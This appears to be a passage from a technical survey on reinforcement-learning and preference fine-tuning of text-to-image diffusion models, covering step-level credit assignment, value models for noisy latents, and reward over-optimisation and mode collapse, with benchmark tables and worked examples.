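Including the noisiest levels in training made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. The problem was probably the reward model rather than the steps. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a diffusion model as the reward model because diffusion models can already process noisy latents. It collects preference pairs at noise levels up to 950 and reports that those from high noise levels are crucial.

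SPO achieved a higher PickScore than DDPO (21.06), Diffusion-DPO (20.98) and D3PO (20.76). The metric is biased towards SPO, whose judge began as PickScore, but SPO also led on three other automatic scores. Training took about 80 GPU-hours including the judge, compared with 384 for Diffusion-DPO. SPO is weaker than Diffusion-DPO at following prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL, it raised the GenEval score from 53.4% to 55.2%, while Diffusion-DPO reached 59.6%. Candidates only a few steps apart have nearly the same layout, so the model learns little about layout from comparisons between them.

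Fully denoising every branch removes the need to judge noisy images. Liu and colleagues describe two such methods in their survey. TempFlow-GRPO creates branches at different steps and compares their final rewards. BranchGRPO grows a tree of paths and adds more branches where the reward varies more.

TempFlow-GRPO requires extra sampling to isolate the effect of each step. Only the branching step adds noise, so any difference between the finished images from the same branching point comes from that step. With ten steps and six branches at each, this takes about 280 network calls, compared with 60 for six ordinary images. The 280 calls produce 60 finished images, each of which provides information about only one step.

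### Rewarding the change in the predicted image

Savani and colleagues estimate the value of each noisy latent by predicting the clean image and scoring the prediction. The credit for a step is the change in that score:

$$g_t = r(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1}), c) - r(\hat{x}_0(x_t), c).$$

A one-jump prediction takes almost no extra compute, because the network has already estimated the noise. But the prediction is a blurred average of all the images that could follow, and its reward differs from the average reward of the sharp images themselves. One method therefore takes five deterministic steps from each latent to get a sharper prediction. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, run all the remaining steps deterministically.

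The two-step chain shows the errors that each estimate introduces:

| Source of credit | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward for both steps | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Exact expected reward | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| One-jump prediction | −0.36 | 0.52 |
| Deterministic completion | −0.21 | 0.96 |

Both estimates correctly penalise the first step. The one-jump prediction leaves out the randomness still to come, so it scores the early states too highly and makes both steps look worse than they were. In this chain that error is the same for every path, so it adds noise to training but no bias. With real images, the error varies with the latent.

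Tong and colleagues justify deterministic completion by noting that noisy and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution of images. This is true over all starting points, but one deterministic image need not represent all the images that noisy sampling could produce from the same latent. For example, from $x_1 = 1.1$, the deterministic sampler gives a reward of −1.21, while noisy sampling averages −1.13.

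The extra scoring makes image generation much slower. With PickScore as the reward, it took 24.4 seconds per update, up from 13.7 with Flow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues put the overhead at 1.8 to 2.4 times, although their timings for ImageReward show a 3.8-fold increase. They still report reaching the same reward in 20% to 40% less total time, because training needed fewer updates. They also report better results at equal time in three of four settings.

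The final models' scores were closer. When both methods trained on PickScore, Savani and colleagues' method scored 0.71 on GenEval and Flow-GRPO scored 0.68. Without guidance, both scored 0.60. In a separate 400 GPU-hour run with GenEval as the reward, their method reached 0.87, compared with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. They took the 0.72 from earlier published results instead of running Flow-GRPO again. Flow-GRPO eventually reaches 0.95, so the gap is evidence that their method learns faster, not that it reaches a higher final score.

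The gains are usually larger in early steps. Savani and colleagues preserve this pattern by normalising all steps together. Normalising each step separately slowed learning but led to a similar final reward.

Tong and colleagues normalise each step separately and add a rule for "turning points", steps where the score starts moving in the same direction as the path's overall change. A turning point receives credit for the whole change from that step to the finished image. This should help when the value estimate misses a delayed effect, but exact values would already include such effects. The rule also uses the final outcome to decide which steps get extra credit, which could introduce bias.

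They reran the other methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the same settings:

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.455 | 21.44 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.967 | 0.958 | 24.02 |
| TempFlow-GRPO's branching alone | 0.970 | 0.969 | 24.45 |
| Stepwise credit with turning points | 0.971 | 0.972 | 24.73 |
| The same, with a stricter definition of turning points | 0.973 | 0.965 | 24.67 |

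The differences on GenEval and text rendering are small, partly because Flow-GRPO already scored close to the maximum on both. The gain is clearer on PickScore, which has no such limit. On that task, stepwise credit also stayed ahead of Flow-GRPO at equal running time, even with the time for its extra sampling included.

### A value model for noisy latents

The remaining option is to train a network to predict $V(x_t)$ directly. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) builds one, StitchVM, from parts of two existing networks. The first layers of the image generator extract features from the noisy latent, and the last layers of a reward model turn those features into a score.

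A small stitching layer connects the two. To decide where to cut the networks, the method tries many pairs of layers and chooses the pair whose features a linear map can match best. It then takes ordinary images, adds noise, and trains the stitching layer and the end of the reward model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V_\omega(x_t) - r(x_0))^2\big].$$

The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of $r(x_0)$ given $x_t$, so the network learns an average of rewards and avoids the error of scoring an average image. Building one value model requires no new human labels and takes about 10 GPU-hours at a resolution of 512 × 512.

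Another bias remains because the network learns which clean images in its training set could have produced a noisy latent, whereas a policy gradient depends on which images the current generator would make from that latent. The two match only if the generator reproduces the training distribution perfectly, and fine-tuning moves the generator further from that distribution.

Accuracy also falls as noise hides more of the image. For a stitched version of the reward model HPSv3, agreement with human preferences fell from 85.5% on clean images to 84.5% at $t = 0.5$ and 75.7% at $t = 0.9$. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a very noisy latent could still become either a good or a bad image.

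With StitchVM, DRaFT can stop sampling at a random noise level and backpropagate the predicted value from there. This gives early steps a training signal without a long chain of gradients. DiffusionNFT can also stop early and use the predicted value in place of the final reward. These results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2 and an image–text matching score as the training rewards:

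| Training | GPU-hours | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-1 | 128 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| DRaFT-1 with StitchVM | 95 | 1.47 | 0.69 |
| DRaFT-3 | 128 | 1.36 | 0.66 |
| DRaFT-3 with StitchVM | 100 | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| DiffusionNFT | 192 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| DiffusionNFT with StitchVM | 85 | 1.50 | 0.68 |

The large quality gain for DRaFT-1 fits the idea that its gradient reaches too few steps to improve composition. DiffusionNFT already trains at all noise levels, and its gain is almost entirely in speed. If the GPU-hours leave out the time spent building the two value models, adding perhaps 20 hours would cancel most of DRaFT-1's time saving but little of DiffusionNFT's.

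### Different rewards need different steps

A reward for the right number of objects can separate good latents from bad ones once the layout appears, while a reward for texture can do so only at later denoising steps. *ReCAST* (Chen, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference when training on several rewards at once.

One method takes images from a stronger generator, adds noise, and has the model being trained complete them. A noise level is informative for a reward if starting from slightly less noise raises the average reward of the completions a lot. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, high noise levels were the most informative for ImageReward and the object composition and legible text rewards. For the other rewards, noise levels across the range were about equally informative.

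Let $d_{i,t}$ be this increase for reward $i$ at step $t$, divided by its average over all steps. ReCAST then sets the weights to

$$W_{i,t} = a_i\,e^{d_{i,t}}\,b_t.$$

The factors $a_i$ and $b_t$ keep each reward's total weight at the value the user chose and give every step the same total weight. Suppose two equally important rewards are spread over two steps. The first reward increases by 1.6 at the noisier step and 0.4 at the cleaner one, while the second increases by 1 at each. The first reward then has 65% of its weight on the noisier step, so the second must have 65% of its weight on the cleaner step to keep the step totals equal, even though its increases are the same at both steps.

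Chen and colleagues compared ReCAST with fixed weights in DiffusionNFT, using five sets of user priorities and three random seeds. With a text reward included, ReCAST raised the combined training score from 2.867 to 2.920 and scored higher in 11 of 15 matched runs, though the gain varied a lot between seeds (standard deviation 0.049). With a GenEval reward instead, the training scores were nearly equal, at 2.878 and 2.881. ReCAST had higher average scores in both settings on four reward models not used in training.

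The runs had equal numbers of updates, but ReCAST also has to measure the rewards first, which takes 10,240 completions at each noise level. If Chen and colleagues used that many at all 25 levels, the measurement took about 3.3 million network calls, nearly twice as many as generating the images for the 60 updates that followed. Several training runs can reuse the measured curves, which reduces the computation per run.

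### One form for most of these methods

*Reward Score Matching* shows that many reward-training methods solve the same regression problem. Let $s_\theta(x_t)$ be the model's estimate of $\nabla\log p_t(x_t)$, which is a rescaled version of its noise prediction. The common loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[C_1(t)\Big(\big\|s_\theta - (s_{\text{ref}} + \gamma_t\,G_t)\big\|^2 + C_2(t)\,\big\|s_\theta - s_{\text{old}}\big\|^2\Big)\Big].$$

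The target is the reference model's prediction plus some reward guidance $G_t$. The second term discourages large moves from the model that generated the latest images. Ideally, the guidance would be

$$G_t^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\nabla V^*(x_t),$$

the direction in which the latent's prospects improve fastest. Here $V^*$ is the version of the value function from the D3PO derivation, which takes the KL penalty into account. Methods differ in how they estimate this direction and how much weight they give it at each noise level:

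| Method | Estimate of the guidance | Weight across steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | Gradient of the finished image's reward, carried back to the step | All steps |
| DRaFT-K | The same | Zero before the last $K$ steps |
| ReFL | Gradient of the reward of the predicted clean image | Late steps only |
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Final reward times the noise added at the step | Set by the sampler |
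| GRPO-Guard | The same | Rescaled at each step |
| TempFlow-GRPO | The same, averaged over six branches | Higher for noisier steps |

DRaFT and policy gradients estimate the same quantity. At $x_1 = 1.1$ in the two-step chain, the final reward multiplied by the added noise averages −1.056, and so does the slope of the reward multiplied by the noise scale of 0.6. Single estimates based on the slope have a standard deviation of 0.72, while those based on the reward have 2.5, or 1.9 after subtracting the average reward. Even with that subtraction, a policy gradient would need about seven branches to match the precision of one reward gradient here, and far more for a latent with thousands of dimensions.

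The choice between these two kinds of estimate determines how noisy the update is and whether the reward must be differentiable. Scoring a predicted image instead of a finished one introduces bias. Adding more branches makes the estimate more precise without changing its target. Restricting noise to a few steps, as MixGRPO does, changes the sampling process and therefore the problem that training solves.

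By contrast, DRaFT and DRaFT-K differ only in weighting, and GRPO-Guard and DDPO differ only in weighting and how they limit updates. Weighting can still determine whether training works. For example, DRaFT-K's zero weights remove the long matrix products that make the full gradient explode. *Reward Score Matching* found that the small correction networks in some gradient methods, including VGG-Flow, had almost no effect and could be removed.

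The common form explains why the two families favour opposite ends of the denoising path. Methods that backpropagate through a predicted image give early steps little weight because their gradients are badly biased at high noise. Improved policy-gradient methods give late steps little weight because their gradient estimates have the most variance at low noise. These schedules compensate for poor gradient estimates and are weak evidence of which steps matter most for the image.

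*Reward Score Matching* therefore tried to improve the weak estimates. With an aesthetic reward, moving branches from early steps to late ones made TempFlow-GRPO learn faster, although the last step was still too noisy to be worth training. With GenEval, concentrating branches on early steps worked better, and the model reached a score of 0.97 with an estimated fifth of TempFlow-GRPO's training compute. The TempFlow-GRPO figures for the GenEval comparison came from a published graph rather than a new run.

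In a toy problem with a known answer, scoring a prediction partway through denoising sometimes worked better than scoring finished images when samples were scarce, because it reduced variance more than it added bias. This supports Savani and colleagues' compromise of using five-step predictions. The common form does not cover Diffusion-DPO and matches DiffusionNFT only approximately.

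## Reward exploitation and loss of variety

A better gradient estimate raises the reward faster, but the reward is only a proxy for what people want. If training goes on long enough, the reward can keep rising while the images get worse, which is known as reward over-optimisation. The images also tend to become more alike. This loss of variety has partly different causes, so fixing one problem may not help much with the other.

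### Images that satisfy the scorer

The plainest example is DDPO's file-size reward, which makes the model add fine texture and sharp edges because JPEG compresses them badly. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the content eventually disappears, leaving only noise, which also compresses badly. Clark and colleagues backpropagated a similar reward and got an octopus with more than eight arms. The scores were correct in both cases, but the reward didn't require the picture to show anything.

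The model used to judge images can also be wrong. In another DDPO experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward again depended on how the vision-language model LLaVA described each image. The diffusion model learned to write text resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

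The problem is easy to see in these images, but a decline in quality is harder to notice when the reward comes from human preferences, so researchers often check it with a second scorer. DDPO's developers trained a model on ImageReward with DPOK's four prompts and also tracked the LAION aesthetic score. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score dropped within 25,000 reward queries. They describe the over-optimisation as neither severe nor unreasonably fast, and the images were still good after 20,000 queries.

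Clark and colleagues' results suggest that much of a measured gain can be specific to one scorer. When they trained DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 with a different set of prompts, it kept 78% of its usual gain in HPSv2 score. When they trained it on PickScore instead, it kept only 21% of that gain, although both scorers are meant to predict which image people prefer. The two scorers may value different real qualities, so exploitation may not explain all of the missing 79%. Still, a developer who looked only at the training reward would greatly overestimate the improvement.

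### Are methods without backpropagation safer?

A reward gradient shows which change to each pixel would raise the score most, so it can lead the generator directly to flaws in the scorer. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by giving the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarding it when an image classifier detected a cat. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes and gave them cat-like textures, which was enough to fool the classifier. A policy gradient uses only the scores of images the model has sampled, so it can exploit a flaw only after one of those images happens to trigger it.

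A policy gradient doesn't use the reward model's gradient, which makes it slower but not necessarily safer. DDPO exploited LLaVA's susceptibility to written words in images without any gradient from LLaVA. Stable Diffusion probably put garbled writing into a few images by chance, and training reinforced the images that scored well.

Policy gradients also reduce variety. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar used DDPO to fine-tune a model that generates faces. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains. Training on the aesthetic reward cut the score from 10.34 to 4.55.

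Backpropagation can also produce images that people prefer to DDPO's. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained models with AlignProp, which uses backpropagation, and with DDPO, using HPSv2 as the reward for both. They then asked people to compare the images, with 500 responses to each question. People preferred AlignProp's images for quality in 82.4% of comparisons and for match to the prompt in 63.6%. AlignProp had reached a higher reward (3.30 against 2.87), so at that stage more reward still meant better images. A fair test of which method is more prone to reward exploitation would compare them at the same reward.

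The practical advantage of a slow optimiser is that developers have more chances to look at the images between the first improvement and the collapse.

### Why the images become alike

A generator can lose variety even when the scorer is accurate. If the objective is only to maximise expected reward, the best generator always produces the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. DDPO, DRaFT and AlignProp all use this objective without a KL penalty, so they should eventually collapse to one image per prompt.

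A KL penalty reduces the loss of variety but doesn't remove it. With the penalty, the ideal generator weights each image's probability under the reference model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the image's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model draws two styles equally often, one scores 0.1 higher, and $\beta = 0.02$. The ideal generator draws the higher-scoring style about 148 times as often as the other, even if people barely notice the difference in quality.

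If the reward ignores the prompt, the same image scores highest for every prompt. The LAION aesthetic predictor is such a reward, which helps explain why DRaFT's images became nearly identical. AlignProp collapsed more severely, producing the same image for every prompt within two epochs of full backpropagation. Prabhudesai and colleagues list over-optimisation as a limitation even when AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of steps.

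In a milder failure, the model fine-tuned with DRaFT on human preference scores sometimes drew richly detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. It had learned to add detail regardless of the prompt, perhaps because people like detail on average.

### Preference losses can drift too

DPO needs no separate reward model, which removes one target for exploitation. When it trains on stored pairs, nothing scores the model's new images, so the model can't learn by trial and error that writing "six" in an image earns a reward.

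DPO still has a reward. Its loss treats $\beta\log(p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}})$ as the score of an image and fits that score to people's choices, but only for images in the dataset. Probabilities must add up to 1, so when training makes rejected images less likely, other images must become more likely, and the loss doesn't control which ones. These can include unrealistic images that nobody has rated.

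Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, show this in a small experiment. They trained a diffusion model on points from a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then applied preference losses that favoured the right half over the left. Diffusion-DPO and two related methods moved points to the right but also pushed many of them off the circle. Every training pair compared two points on the circle, so no pair had an off-circle point as the rejected example.

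Realistic images are thought to occupy a similarly thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Wang and colleagues therefore count prediction errors more heavily in directions that are likely to lead out of it. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the true noise and the network's prediction, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the reference model's prediction responds to small changes in the noisy latent. Their method, APO, replaces the squared error $\|\delta\|^2$ in Diffusion-DPO with

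$$R(\delta) = \|\delta\|^2 + \lambda\,\|J^\top\delta\|^2.$$

The prediction changes quickly in directions that leave the manifold and slowly in directions along it. With $\lambda = 0.8$, an error in a direction where $J$ scales changes by a factor of 3 gets a weight of 8.2. If the factor is 0.1, the weight is 1.008, almost the same as in ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

Computing $J^\top\delta$ exactly would take a backward pass through the reference model. APO instead adds a tiny random change to the latent, runs the reference model again and measures the difference. This takes one extra forward pass per image and about 5% more memory.

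FID, which measures the gap between the statistics of generated and real images, generally rose on COCO photographs during training with Diffusion-DPO and its variants, but fell from about 20 to 16.65 with APO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two automatic measures of variety also stayed higher with APO than with Diffusion-DPO, and the difference grew during training. The rising FID is only suggestive evidence of drift, because a model that people prefer for its painterly style would also move away from the statistics of photographs.

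People judged only the Stable Diffusion XL version. Forty participants each rated 50 sets of images from the original model, Diffusion-DPO and APO. They preferred APO in 78% of comparisons for realism and 76% for aesthetic quality.

The method clearly helps, but the explanation for it seems incomplete. The loss falls when the error on a preferred image shrinks and also when the error on a rejected image grows. APO gives extra weight to the sensitive directions in both cases, so it rewards errors on rejected images more when they lie in the directions that are supposed to be dangerous. The measurement of $J$ may also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues change the latent by about 0.001 and train with 16-bit numbers, whose neighbouring values near 1 are at least 0.004 apart. Unless the reference model ran at higher precision, much of the measured difference could be rounding error.

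APO is also sensitive to $\lambda$. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its ImageReward score fell from 0.689 at $\lambda = 0.8$ to 0.571 at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.4$, its PickScore was 21.43, slightly below ordinary Diffusion-DPO's 21.55.

### Penalties, early stopping and smaller LoRA weights

Stopping training early is the simplest remedy. DDPO's developers inspected the saved models by hand and used the last one before the images deteriorated. They say no general method exists for preventing over-optimisation, and cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), whose work on language models suggests that a KL penalty may achieve no more than stopping early.

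The evidence on KL penalties for images is mixed. DPOK's penalty prevented over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes when the model trained on a single prompt. But after 20,000 reward queries, DDPO without a penalty scored higher than DPOK's published results on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because DDPO trained one model on all four prompts and DPOK trained a separate model for each.

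Clark and colleagues compared three remedies by training DRaFT-LV on HPSv2 and using PickScore to check whether the improvement carried over. They stopped training earlier, added a KL penalty, or finished training and then multiplied the LoRA correction by a number $s$ below 1. Setting $s = 0$ restores the original model, and $s = 1$ gives the fully trained one. Scaling the LoRA correction worked best and is also the easiest to tune, because a developer can try many values of $s$ on one finished model, whereas each strength of the KL penalty needs its own training run.

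The comparison put the KL penalty at a disadvantage because Clark and colleagues applied it only at the last denoising step, while DPOK applies it at every step. The model used for evaluation was also not very independent of the training reward. HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same image–text network, OpenCLIP-H, so they may share blind spots. The test included no human evaluation.

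### Combining rewards

A second reward helps if the two scorers have different flaws, because an image then has to exploit the flaws of both to score well. For their largest model, Clark and colleagues added PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. The weights differ so much because the three gradients have very different sizes, and the team chose them by looking at images from a few settings. They still scaled the LoRA correction to 0.75 afterwards to reduce overfitting, so combining rewards wasn't enough by itself.

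Another option is to train a separate model for each reward and average their LoRA weights. Prabhudesai and colleagues did this with an aesthetic reward and a compressibility reward, and an equal mix gave the highest combined score. Developers can change the mix without further training. But if both models have learned to exploit their own scorers, averaging may only reduce the resulting faults without removing them.

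In DanceGRPO's experiments, training the flow-matching model FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone lowered its GenEval score, and adding a reward for matching the prompt raised it above its original level. GenEval is an automatic test of composition, so this result doesn't rule out damage elsewhere.

### Methods designed to keep variety

Clark and colleagues tried two direct fixes for DRaFT's collapse, but neither was satisfactory. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units to make it harder to exploit, but the images were still nearly identical. Rewarding differences between images in the same batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised.

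Barceló and colleagues instead changed which steps DDPO trains. Early steps settle the large features of a face, and they found that these steps caused most of the change in DDPO's images. Their method, HRF, takes an existing image, adds noise up to a chosen level, generates several completions from there and applies DDPO only to those remaining steps. A variant called HRF-D picks the noise level automatically by weighing the gain in reward against the distance from the starting image. With the aesthetic reward, they measured:

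| Training | Aesthetic score | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | 10.34 |
| DDPO | 5.55 | 4.55 |
| HRF | 5.18 | 9.89 |
| HRF-D | 5.41 | 9.59 |

HRF kept nearly all the variety but achieved only 16% of DDPO's gain in reward, so it avoided losing variety mostly by changing the model little. HRF-D did better, with 68% of DDPO's gain and 13% of its loss in variety. The table lacks the most useful comparison, DDPO stopped when its reward reached 5.41, so it is unknown whether HRF-D improves on early stopping. The evidence is also limited to automatic scores on a model that generates only faces.

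A higher Vendi score isn't always better. When DDPO trained the same model to make images that compress well, the score rose from 10.34 to 13.04. Some of the added variety may come from images that no longer look like the original model's faces, so Barceló and colleagues prefer scores close to the original model's.

For flow-matching models, Liu and colleagues describe several remedies in their 2026 survey of group-relative methods. DiverseGRPO sorts the images for a prompt into clusters of similar content and adds a bonus to each reward,

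$$r_i' = r_i + \frac{\lambda}{|C_i|},$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of images in the same cluster. Each cluster shares a total bonus of $\lambda$, so an image gains more by being unusual. If 20 of 24 images look alike and the other four form a second cluster, with $\lambda = 1$, each of the 20 gets 0.05 and each of the four gets 0.25. DiverseGRPO also applies a stronger KL penalty to the early steps. The survey gives these results:

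| Method | Main idea | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| DiverseGRPO | Bonus for images in small clusters | Vendi score 13% to 18% higher at similar quality |
| DRIFT | Small changes to prompts, less weight on extreme scores, and a bonus for coverage | 9% to 43% more variety at the same alignment |
| DisCo | Penalty for similar faces within one image | 98.6% distinct faces, compared with less than 50% before |

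DisCo's result is the easiest to interpret, because near-identical faces in a group picture are an obvious fault and the reward targets them directly. The other two results show that a better trade-off between reward and variety is possible. However, the Vendi score is computed automatically, and the survey mentions no human judges for any of the three.

Two further methods, GARDO and DDRL, change the penalty itself. GARDO penalises images mainly where the reward model is uncertain, on the theory that its errors lie there. DDRL reverses the KL divergence, measuring it from the data to the fine-tuned model, which penalises dropping a style far more heavily. If the real data contains ten styles in equal amounts and the fine-tuned model draws only one, the usual divergence, measured from the model to the data, is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. With $\beta = 0.01$, a reward gain of 0.023 would offset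 the penalty for losing nine styles. Measured from the data to the model, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives no probability to styles that exist in the data.

Human studies of flow-matching models rarely test for loss of variety. For example, people in the Neighbor GRPO study only compared the method's images with those of other methods. A model that produced one excellent picture over and over could win every comparison. People would need to see many images for the same prompt side by side to detect the repetition.
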